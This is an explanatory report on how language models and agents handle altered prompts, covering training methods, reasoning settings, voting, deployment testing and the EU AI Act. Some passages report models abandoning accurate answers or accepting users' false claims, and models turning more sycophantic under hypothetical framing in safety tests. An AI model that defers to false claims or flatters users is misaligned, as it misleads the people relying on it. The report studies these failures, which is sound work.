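Developers can add typos and rewordings to training data so that a model learns to handle them. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tried this on six small code models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, two of which were the same model in different number formats. They took about 30,000 programming requests with solutions and altered only the wording of the requests. The nine kinds of change affected typing (typos, swapped letters and changed capitals), word choice (such as synonyms) and whole sentences (such as translating a request into another language and back). They trained the models further on either the original or the altered requests, then tested them on 161 Python problems from HumanEval.

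| | No further training | Trained on clean requests | Trained on perturbed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 26.1% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Perturbed score | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| Relative degradation | 78.2% | 12.8% | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the gain on perturbed requests came from ordinary further training, which raised the score by 20 points. Training on perturbed requests instead added only another half point and lowered the score on clean requests by one point. This narrowed the gap between the average clean and perturbed scores from 4.6 to 3.1 points, but two-thirds of the narrowing came from the lower clean score.

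The effect also varied by model. Using perturbed requests instead of clean ones raised one CodeLlama model's perturbed score from 25.4% to 29.3%, but lowered the score of DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six models, from 45.2% to 42.4%.

Liu and colleagues found the best balance between clean scores and robustness when 50% to 70% of the training requests were perturbed. They then fixed the share at 60% and varied the size of the training set. Doubling it from 30,000 to 60,000 requests lowered relative degradation by another 25% to 35% in four of the six models. Tripling it brought little further benefit for most models and slightly lowered some scores.

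Training on one kind of typing error may have helped StarCoderBase-1B, the smallest model, handle another. After training on requests with typos, it solved 16.0% of problems with changed capitals, compared with 14.8% after training on clean requests. But it did slightly worse on typos, the error it had trained on, solving 16.8% compared with 17.5% after clean training. These gaps amount to one or two problems out of 161, so chance could explain them. Preliminary tests in Java and C++ had notably worse results than those in Python, so the findings may not hold for other programming languages.

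### Penalizing answers that differ

Training on perturbed examples teaches a model to answer each version of a question correctly, but it never compares the answers to two versions. Consistency training adds that comparison. All training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss, which is high when the model does its task badly. Consistency training adds a penalty to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × D(p, q)

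Here q is the set of probabilities the model gives to its possible answers to a question, and p is the set it gives for a variant of that question. D measures how far the two sets diverge, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following quantity over every possible answer a:

D(p, q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

Suppose an agent chooses between two tools with probabilities of 90% and 10%, but renaming the tools changes these to 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If renaming had no effect, the divergence would be zero.

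The penalty is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer both times, so the task loss has to keep the answers correct. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes the weight λ as controlling a trade-off between following instructions and robustness. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that consistency training needs no correct answers, and its title refers to the risk that bad behavior may become more consistent too.

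In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) applied the method to agents that call tools. An agent can learn to pick a tool by its familiar name without using its description, and will then fail when the tool is renamed. They therefore replaced every name with a neutral label, such as "function_01". For each training task, they also made a second list of tools with new labels, a different order and a worse copy of each tool, such as one described as slower. They penalized the agent when its probability of choosing a tool from one list differed from its probability of choosing the equivalent tool from the other.

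They tested two small models on 2,501 requests under 13 kinds of change not used in training. These included typos, misleading extra tools, and a cheaper or faster tool under an unfamiliar name. The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, perturbed | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
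| Standard | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Varied tool lists and neutral labels | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| The same, with the consistency penalty | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

The gains carried over to the new changes but came mostly from the varied lists and neutral labels. The penalty added 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. Tajdini and colleagues trained each version only once, so another training run might give a different result.

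Some of the new changes also resembled the ones in training. Learning to avoid a tool described as slower prepares an agent well to choose one described as faster. When Tajdini and colleagues left the worse copies out of training, the smaller model's accuracy on requests for a cheaper or faster option fell from 53.6% to 48.1%.

In longer tasks, the gain in robustness didn't lead to better results. On τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer over many turns, the larger model's score dropped least under perturbation when it was trained with the penalty. But the version with standard training still scored higher, both on the original tasks and under every group of perturbations.

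The method did repair one severe weakness in an older agent, AgentLM-7B, which shops on a simulated website using two actions called "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5. After consistency training, it scored 76.0 with the new names. But when the researchers swapped the names so that each suggested the other action, it scored zero before and after training. The method therefore still needs software that replaces the real names with neutral labels whenever the agent runs. Training also takes more compute, because the full version generates an extra group of responses for every training prompt.

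### Learning from the majority answer

Consistency training can also use a model's own answers as targets. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B each training question in 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half of the wordings produced the same answer, they trained the model to give that answer to every wording. They also adjusted the model's probabilities for wordings where it was less confident to match those for wordings where it was most confident.

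Across 11 tests of language understanding, the chance that two wordings would get the same answer rose by an average of 11.6 points. The average F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false classifications, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the majority answer alone produced gains of 11.7 and 8.4 points, so also matching probabilities added little.

These gains carried over fairly well. Hejabi and colleagues trained the model on one test and tried it on another, in 80 combinations. Agreement rose in 64 of them, and the average gain was 7.5 points. The model also generally improved on wordings left out of training. However, all the wordings were undamaged templates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps with typos.

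The method can also reinforce mistakes, because the majority answer may be wrong. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Llama 3.2 3B became more consistent, with agreement rising from 59.5% to 65.1%, but its F1 score fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

Some penalties compare a model's probabilities one token at a time, but in longer answers, a small difference at a single token can change the rest of the answer. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses such a penalty on models that handle both images and text, and leaves open whether reducing the penalty also reduces disagreement between final answers.

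### Cleaning the input first

A model can also try to repair a damaged prompt before acting on it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, call this self-denoising. They used an attack algorithm to find misspellings and replacement words that lowered accuracy as much as possible. In one example, "Evaluate the sentiment" became "Estimating the emotion". They then showed the model examples of damaged instructions with their corrections and asked it to repair a new one. In a second version, they repeated this until the text stopped changing, for at most five rounds. In a third, they first trained the model on 2,900 pairs of damaged and undamaged texts.

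They compared self-denoising with three other methods on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, an older model from Google. The table shows the average share of accuracy the models lost.

| Method | Misspelled instructions | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Repeated repair | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Repeated repair after training | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over several versions of the instruction | 3.7% | 13.0% |
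| Training internal states to match | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Substituting more predictable words | 11.0% | 18.2% |

Without additional training, repeated repair removed about 80% of the loss from misspellings but only 28% of the loss from replaced words. A misspelled word usually still shows which word the writer meant, while a wrong but correctly spelled word may not. Training helped much more with replaced words. However, some training pairs came from the same collection as the test instructions, so the trained version may do worse on unfamiliar material.

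Substituting more predictable words increased the losses. Models tend to handle familiar wording better, but a more predictable sentence doesn't necessarily restore the original meaning.

A company only has to repair a fixed instruction once, but repairing users' messages would take at least one extra model call per message. The experiment covered only three simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Correcting the wording also can't supply a figure missing from a request or reveal a false one in a well-written document.

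### More reasoning

Users of many recent models can set the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Kelly and colleagues tested how this setting affects reliability on Google's exam of easy questions. The table shows family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16, and the average number of thinking tokens the model used.

| Model and effort | Thinking tokens | All families | Math and rule-following | Vision |
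|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 204 | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 14 | 74.3% | 57.2% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest | 9,852 | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 787 | 86.8% | 95.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | 6,616 | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 29 | 63.1% | 55.1% | 66.8% |

Reasoning helped far more with symbols and text than with pictures. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its score by 42.4 points on math and rule-following but by only 3.1 on vision. Averaged over all 18 models, higher effort raised scores by 28.5 points on questions with strict rules for the answer and by 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. More reasoning can catch a mistake in a procedure, but it may not help a model that has misread the picture.

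The effort setting also determined which model came first on this exam. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Neon by 6.6 points at the highest setting but trailed it by 12.5 at the low one. Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each lost 18 to 20 points at low effort, while Neon's score hardly changed.

However, "low" effort means something different for each model. At that setting, Neon used 787 thinking tokens, more than Astra used at its highest, and Astra used 14. Companies count these tokens differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but 14 tokens leave almost no room for intermediate steps. A buyer comparing the two models at low effort is therefore comparing very different amounts of thinking.

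Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting made its answers more consistent. Its chance of answering a question correctly on all four tries rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. Its chance of answering correctly at least once in four tries stayed at 97.9%, so the extra reasoning did not make more questions solvable.

More thinking can also fail to improve results. Neon used about 12 times as many tokens at its highest setting and gained nothing measurable. Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 23 times as many, and its vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. Chance may account for some of that fall, since there were only 51 families of vision questions, but the extra tokens brought no improvement. A small amount of thinking can provide most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 28.6 points between no thinking and low effort, and only 8.1 more between low and high.

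The exam measures consistency across repeated runs and related questions, but reasoning may help less when the prompt itself is damaged. To test this, Romanou and colleagues added typos to prompts, deleted function words and put extra spaces between words, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning, a method called chain-of-thought prompting.

| | Clean score | Perturbed score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
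| Without written reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning raised the score on perturbed questions by 1.43 points, but it also raised the score on clean questions by 1.02 points, so only 0.41 points of the gain came from a smaller loss under perturbation. Across 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers and turned 1,454 correct answers into wrong ones.

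The perturbed questions seem to have affected the reasoning as well. GPT-5 rated the quality of each written solution from 0 to 100, and its ratings averaged about two points lower for perturbed questions. Solutions with better-rated reasoning more often had correct answers, but GPT-5 could see the correct answer while rating, which may have strengthened that link. In the small experiment by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, wrong-key typos reduced GPT-5.4's performance more with reasoning turned on than with it off, so reasoning is not a dependable defense against typos.

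### Voting and combining models

If three models each answer 95% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is much more accurate than any one of them. The vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

If three models are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, taking a majority vote reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.7%. The gain is smaller if the models make some of their mistakes on the same questions, and it disappears if they share all their errors. For example, if all three get the same 4% of questions wrong and each makes independent errors on another 1%, each is still 95% accurate, but the vote is right only about 96% of the time.

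Models share many failures on Google's exam. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models gave a wrong answer at least once, and 78 of the 108 answers were wrong. The three other questions in the same family drew only 11 wrong answers in total. If three of the 108 answers to the first question were picked at random, most of them would be correct only about 19% of the time, while a single answer would be correct 28% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most models get wrong, unless their wrong answers differ enough for the correct one to win with fewer than half the votes.

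This question was an extreme case of a broader pattern. In the families where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for an average of 61% of the failures, compared with the 43% that Kelly and colleagues would expect if each model's failures fell on random questions in the family. They selected questions that earlier models had failed, so shared failures are probably more common on this exam than in everyday use. Still, the pattern means we can't assume that models from different companies fail independently.

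Asking one model several times has a similar limit. At its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra repeats nearly all of its errors when asked again, so voting among its answers could hardly improve its score. At low effort, it is right 94.9% of the time on a single try and gets at least one of four tries right 97.9% of the time. Voting could therefore help more at low effort, although a correct answer that appears only once in four tries would probably lose.

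Another option is to run several versions of the prompt and take the majority answer. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, this removed about half of the performance loss from misspelled instructions and a quarter of the loss from replaced words. The model had to process every item once per version, so five versions would take about five times as much computation. Voting works best for short answers that software can compare, and is harder with three reports or three agents that have each taken different actions. Disagreement can still show which answers a person should check.

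### Can fixing one weakness create another?

Research on image classifiers suggests that protection against one kind of change can weaken protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that this must happen in a simple statistical model where a classifier can rely on one strong clue or many faint ones. A tiny change to every part of the input can reverse all the faint clues, while a large change to one part can reverse the strong clue. A classifier that resists one change is therefore exposed to the other. They also trained real image classifiers against several kinds of attack at once, and none was as robust to each kind as a classifier trained against that kind alone.

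Their proof concerns deliberate attacks on images, and it doesn't show that training a language model on typos must make it worse at handling synonyms. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by training StarCoderBase-1B on different groups of changes and measuring the share of programming problems it solved under each.

| Trained on | Clean | Typing errors | Changed words | Changed sentences |
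|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean requests | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Typing errors | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Changed words | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Changed sentences | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Compared with training on clean requests, training on typing errors raised the score on those errors by 1.3 points but lowered it by 3.2 points on changed words and 2.3 points on changed sentences. The clean score also fell by 3.4 points, so these losses may reflect weaker programming ability overall rather than a conflict between kinds of robustness. Relative degradation on changed sentences improved from 11.3% to 7.3%.

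Training on all three groups also gave a different result from the one for images. It produced the highest scores on typing errors and changed words, and the second highest on changed sentences. The experiment used one small model, and many of the differences amount to only a few problems, so it can't rule out that a language model must give up one kind of robustness to gain another. But it gives no evidence of such a trade-off, and none of the other experiments on language models demonstrates a general one.

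A method that helps with one kind of altered input can still hurt with another. Agrawal and colleagues gave their instruction-repair models additional training, which reduced the loss from replaced words but doubled the loss from misspellings, from 1.5% to 3.0%.

Tajdini and colleagues found a clearer case when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with just one similar tool added to each list, without shuffling the tools or adding a worse copy of each. With the names hidden, the agent learned to choose by position. On requests for a cheaper or faster option, it was right 70.8% of the time when the correct tool came first and 16.5% when the more expensive or slower one came first. This new weakness came from a gap in the training data. Shuffling the lists and adding the worse copies reduced it, raising accuracy on these requests from 43.7% to 53.6%.

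## How should deployers choose, test and limit these models?

No training method, reasoning setting or voting scheme makes a model right every time. Deployers should choose the model that does best in the conditions their users create, then limit the harm a wrong answer can do. Those conditions vary by use. In recent experiments on health, finance and public information, everyday wording did little harm, while false claims, missing words and unreliable answers from the user had much larger effects.

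### Health questions from the public

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested two changes that people without medical training might make to a question. One put a false health claim before the question, with a warning that the claim was unsupported. The other replaced medical terms with everyday words. Four small models were each given 100 items from each of three datasets. PubMedQA has research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe, and MedQA has multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. The third asks whether a tweet is for COVID-19 vaccines, against them or neutral.

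Average accuracy on the original prompts was 63.4%. Everyday wording lowered it by 1.4 points and false claims by 7.2. In the paper's summary, the share of answers that changed under false claims is 9% to 38%, but the detailed results include a rate as low as 5%. In one example, a tweet welcomed good news about a vaccine. When the prompt included the claim that natural immunity is always better than vaccine immunity, all four models stopped classifying the tweet as favorable, although the claim had no bearing on the tweet writer's opinion.

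The losses depended on both the model and the task. False claims lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the tweets by 19 points but raised its MedQA score by two. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Zhao and Yang write that the 95% intervals for the original and false-claim prompts don't overlap, but in their own table the intervals overlap for three of the four models. The exception is Mistral-7B, whose score fell from 57.7% to 45.3%.

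All four models are small and fairly old, but other models have the same problem. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. Users can also introduce a false claim by accident. Which?, a British consumer organization, asked ChatGPT a question that assumed a £25,000 yearly limit on Isas, a type of tax-free savings account. The limit is £20,000, but ChatGPT didn't correct the mistake.

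*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested how three models handle damaged text. All three classified the sentiment of tweets and the disease in medical abstracts, and two also answered questions about medical notes. Joshi misspelled words, deleted them, or replaced them with words that sound alike, such as "decease" for "disease", each at three levels of severity. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases, and fell by more than half in 15.

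The 270 cases come from only 72 conditions, each of which Joshi scored with three or four measures, so they provide less evidence than they seem to. Counting one measure per condition, performance held steady or improved in 40 conditions, fell by 5% to 50% in 28, and fell by more than 50% in four. All four of those conditions involved deleted words, and part of the loss is unavoidable because no model can use information that is no longer in the text.

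A higher score under perturbation isn't always an improvement. One model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as describing a tumor, but the dataset's answer was a digestive disease. When Joshi altered words such as "carcinoma", the model gave the expected answer. Its score rose because the changes hid accurate evidence that the abstract described a tumor.

### Financial advice that depends on one answer

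Financial advisers ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, but people often answer differently when asked again. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how much this changes models' advice. They used a US survey that asked the same households about risk in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers. Among households where the same person replied both times, 41% gave a different answer in 2009.

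The researchers gave seven recent models the profiles of 800 of these households and asked what share of each household's financial assets to put in stocks. Each profile had two versions, identical except for the answer about risk. Between versions, the recommended share changed by an average of 10.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the steadiest model, and 16.3 for Mistral Large 4. Among households whose answer about risk had changed, the models' averages ranged from 24 to 35 points. When the researchers submitted the same prompt twice, the recommended share changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

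A company that tested its adviser only with repeated runs would therefore conclude that the advice was stable. Rewriting the prompt wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the gap between a household's two recommendations stayed nearly the same under three other versions of the prompt.

The new answer is not a meaning-preserving perturbation. A client who has become more cautious should get more cautious advice, so the question is how far the advice should move. Bakshi and colleagues calculate this with a standard formula for unreliable measurements:

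λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated from the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers. R² is the share of the variation in answers that a household's other facts predict. With ρ = 0.47 and R² = 0.21, λ is 0.33, so an adviser should treat a change of one level as a change of about a third of a level. The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this justifies.

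That comparison depends on uncertain assumptions. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so some people may really have changed their minds, which would make their answers more reliable than 0.47 suggests. If reliability were 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice would have moved about as far as it should, while the other six models' advice would still have moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as it should. However, the size of the swings doesn't depend on the formula, and the swings were just as large in a second dataset where people answered six months apart with no crisis in between.

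### Public information that changes from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff hand-graded the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They checked whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic questions.

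Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. Clear inconsistencies were rare. More often, a chatbot presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A chatbot can give such an answer consistently and still be wrong for a user in Scotland.

The Open Data Institute tested models on more than 22,000 questions about British public services and found very high variance in every model. The models also became less accurate when the prompt included examples to follow, which many developers add to improve answers. A company should therefore test a model with the exact prompt it plans to use.

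### Choosing a model for particular conditions

Deployers should first decide what counts as a failure. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply methods from the engineering of machines and software to AI. They would count an unauthorized action or a privacy breach as a failure even if the final answer is correct, and would count handing a case to a person as a success when the system lacks the information to answer.

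The next step is to list the conditions the system will meet, including who will use it, what they will ask, which documents and tools it will depend on, and what is likely to go wrong with each. Old emails and support records are better sources for this list than a researcher's guesses because they also show how common each problem is. Joshi cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typos. A health service with similar users should give typos some weight in its tests, but much less than they get in a benchmark that misspells half the words in every question.

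Conditions also differ in how much harm an error does. Let f be the share of questions that fall under a condition, P the model's score there as a fraction, and h the harm of one wrong answer. Then:

expected harm per question = f₁(1 − P₁)h₁ + f₂(1 − P₂)h₂ + …

The choice of model can change with these weights. In Zhao and Yang's results, GPT-4.1 Nano did better on clinical questions (MedQA) and Llama 3.1 8B did better on research questions (PubMedQA), with or without false claims.

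| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions, clean | 76% | 52% |
| Research questions, false claims | 73% | 43% |
| Clinical questions, clean | 60% | 72% |
| Clinical questions, false claims | 59% | 68% |

Suppose a health service expects 10 research questions and 90 clinical ones in every 100. If every error does one unit of harm, Llama's expected harm with false claims is 10 × 0.27 + 90 × 0.41 = 39.6 units. The next table gives this figure for both models, along with the figure if an error on a research question does four times as much harm.

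| Expected harm per 100 questions | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, all errors equal | 38.4 | 30.0 |
| False claims, all errors equal | 39.6 | 34.5 |
| Clean, research errors four times as harmful | 45.6 | 44.4 |
| False claims, research errors four times as harmful | 47.7 | 51.6 |

GPT-4.1 Nano is the better choice if all errors are equally harmful. If research errors are four times as harmful, GPT-4.1 Nano is slightly better on clean questions and Llama is better when prompts contain false claims. In that case, Llama is the better choice overall if more than about 24% of prompts contain false claims.

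The calculation is reliable only if the scores behind it are. Llama's 30-point lead on research questions with false claims is far too large to be chance, but GPT-4.1 Nano's nine-point lead on clinical questions is only about 1.3 standard errors, so a larger test might reverse it. The weights also help only to rank the models, not to show that the best one is good enough. The better model would still get about a third of medical questions wrong, so neither should answer them alone.

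A weighted average can also hide a rare condition in which a model does very badly. A deployer should therefore set a minimum score for every condition where an error could cause serious harm, and reject any model that falls below it, whatever its average. A general leaderboard can't replace these checks. Even between two sets of agent tasks, the models whose scores dropped least on one were often not those whose scores dropped least on the other.

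### How much testing is enough?

If a model has a failure rate of p and the test cases are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A model with no failures in 100 trials may still fail up to 3% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. Showing this separately for each of twelve conditions takes about 3,600 trials.

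That number is enough if the company launches the system only when all twelve conditions pass. If the true failure rate is 1% or more in any condition, that condition has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the company instead allows the system to operate in whichever conditions pass, it could wrongly approve any of the twelve. To keep the total risk of a wrong approval at 5%, it needs about 550 trials per condition, or 6,600 in all.

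Good models can fail this test too. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure, but only about a 3% chance of doing so in all twelve conditions. A practical test should allow a few failures and include more trials to compensate. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 470 trials if one failure is allowed and about 630 if two are. The tester has to fix these numbers beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks good will pass some models that should have failed.

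Related test cases, such as several wordings of one question, count for less than independent ones. If each question appears in m versions and the results within a question have a correlation of r, the test is worth roughly this many independent trials:

effective number of trials = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose a tester writes 30 questions in ten wordings each and the model answers all 300 correctly. With r = 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.5% instead of 1%. A test without failures gives no information about r, so the tester has to estimate it from earlier results or assume a high value. A chatbot that answers the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers, which can show how steady it is on those questions but little about how it handles others.

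It is better to use 300 different questions in each condition, but the same 300 can be used for all twelve conditions because each gets its own bound. The questions should be a random sample of what users ask, because the bound applies only to the kinds of question in the test.

Short questions cost little to run. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for the 47,264 requests in their main audit, so 3,600 similar requests would cost less than $8. They also didn't need to write correct answers, because their audit compared two pieces of advice for the same person. Most tests need someone to write the correct answers and check the grading, which costs far more than running the questions. A long agent task can also cost many times as much to run as a short question.

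### Limits that reduce the harm from errors

Some safeguards have been tested in experiments, while others rest mainly on engineering practice. Among safeguards against unreliable information from users, asking the user to clarify has the best evidence. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 200 households, using a scripted client whose latest answer about risk differed by one level from the previous one. When the models gave advice immediately, the change moved the recommended share of stocks by an average of 33.5 points. When the client was first asked about the change and said the new answer was a mistake, the difference fell to 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved slightly more than it had without the question.

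Telling the models that such answers are unreliable worked less well than having them ask a clarifying question. The warning cut the unwanted swing to 17.8 points, but it also cut the response to a deliberate change by about half. In the main audit, it raised the average recommendation for clients who wanted no risk from 4% stocks to 22%. But the clarifying question was tested under ideal conditions, because the researchers wrote it for the adviser and the client's replies were clear. A real system would also have to recognize when to ask, and agents often fail to do so when information is missing.

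A company could also ask the model a few important questions several times and send any conflicting answers to a person. But agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is right, since some errors recur every time.

Handing uncertain cases to people works only if the company can tell which cases are uncertain. The most accurate agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested fails a fifth of its tasks, and its confidence ratings barely help identify the failures. If the company has time to check 100 of 1,000 tasks and picks them at random, it will find about 20 of the 200 failures. It would find more with a signal that better predicted failure, so a company should measure how well its signal works before relying on it.

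The reviewer may also miss the error. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report, which found that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system's judgment over their own. A reviewer who sees only a fluent answer has little to check it against. The system should therefore show the source document and the figures it used, and the company should occasionally insert known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

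Pan and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the permissions it needs and checking its actions with separate software that it can't switch off. A rule that blocks refunds above $100 until an employee approves them works the same way however the customer words the request. They also recommend making actions reversible where possible and matching the response to the risk, whether by keeping extra records, asking for confirmation, pausing the agent or shutting it down. The case for these controls comes mostly from engineering practice, not from trials that measure how many agent errors they prevent. But unlike every other safeguard here, a fixed limit on what an agent can do doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake.

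Requiring an employee to approve a model's actions is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit, because someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Companies should require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting records or publishing a document.

Once the system is in use, the company has to count the tasks it handles as well as its failures. If the system fails on 12 of 10,000 tasks in one month and 20 of 25,000 in the next, the number of failures has risen but the failure rate has fallen from 0.12% to 0.08%. Users won't report errors they don't notice, so staff should also check a random sample of completed work.

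Failures often come in clusters, which makes trends harder to judge. Pan and colleagues show this with records of how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Allowing for clusters raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the decline could no longer be distinguished from no change. A language model's failures can also cluster, for example when one faulty document causes dozens of wrong answers in an afternoon.

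Pan and colleagues also advise retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, prompt, tools or procedures change. Strong evidence supports this advice. Changing only the reasoning effort reordered the top models on Google's exam, and adding examples to the prompt made the Open Data Institute's models less accurate. How a company accesses a model can also matter. After an earlier test by Full Fact, AI companies objected that the models it had accessed through their developer interfaces differed from those the public uses. A company should retest with a fixed set of cases, including past failures, to detect what has changed, and add new cases so that nobody tunes the system to the old ones.

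### What this means for safety testing

Developers test whether a model lies, helps with dangerous requests or flatters its users. These tests often use a few carefully written scenarios, and a result under one wording may not hold under another.

A five-day project in 2026 tested 14 models for this effect. It used seven prompts from tests of honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, changing the formatting, tone and framing. Each model answered the original prompts 20 times and each variation four times, and other language models graded the replies.

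On the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more under the variations than when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was less clear on the other two tests. Hypothetical framing consistently made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, but most other changes had no consistent effect. More capable models were not generally steadier, and changes in tone did not have clearly larger effects than changes in formatting.

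These results are only suggestive. Seven prompts are too few to represent three kinds of behavior, and with four runs graded yes or no, one different reply moves a score by 25 points. Hypothetical framing was one of many changes tested, so it may stand out partly by chance. Calling a situation hypothetical can also change what a prompt means. But the experiment shows that safety tests need repeated runs of the original prompt as much as other robustness tests do.

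Testing only one wording can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 80% of users word a request in a way that never gets a harmful reply, while the other 20% use a wording that gets one 10% of the time. The overall rate is 2%. A tester who runs the first wording 300 times will see no failures and may report a rate below 1%, but that bound applies only to the first wording. Testing one wording can also make a model look less safe than it is, since an unusual prompt may produce alarming behavior that hardly any other wording does.

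Safety testers should write each scenario in several ways, vary the developer's standing instructions as well as the user's message, and report both the average and the worst result. When they compare two models, they should use the same wordings for both. A small difference under one prompt is weak evidence that either model is safer.

### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and by which measures. Under the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they should also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies,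 including those that arise from their interaction with people.

The article sets no minimum score and no list of perturbations to test. The required statement covers accuracy, so a developer might try to satisfy it with only a score on clean inputs, from which a buyer could learn little about how the model handles misspelled requests or outdated documents. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal problems and gaps in these provisions. The Act directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which could make the requirement more precise.

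As of December 2026, Article 15 does not apply. It would have applied to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadlines in July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the first group of systems, which includes those used in recruitment and credit. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

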